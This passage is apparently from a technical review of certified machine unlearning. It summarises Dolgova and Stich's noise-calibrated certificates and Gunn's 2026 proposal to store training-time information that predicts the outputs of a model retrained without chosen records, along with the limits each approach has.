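Dolgova and Stich point out that the contradiction works only if retraining to an 86% chance of a good model takes about as long as retraining to 95%, and it might be quicker. The argument also applies only to certificates that ignore how the model was trained. Dolgova and Stich avoid the argument by adding only enough noise to cover the distance between the original model and a retrained one, which is usually much smaller than the worst-case distance. But they estimate that distance rather than prove a limit on it, so the certificate depends on the estimate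 being accurate.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, reaches a similar conclusion about unlearning proofs that ignore the training algorithm. The paper proposes that the developer instead do extra work during the original training and store information that can later be used to predict what the model would have output if trained without chosen records. The predictions can be as accurate as the developer likes, but halving the error roughly quadruples the training and storage required. The proof assumes that small changes to the training data have limited effects, which Gunn has checked only on a very small language model. The scheme predicts a retrained model's outputs without producing its weights, so it would not give a developer an unlearned model to release.
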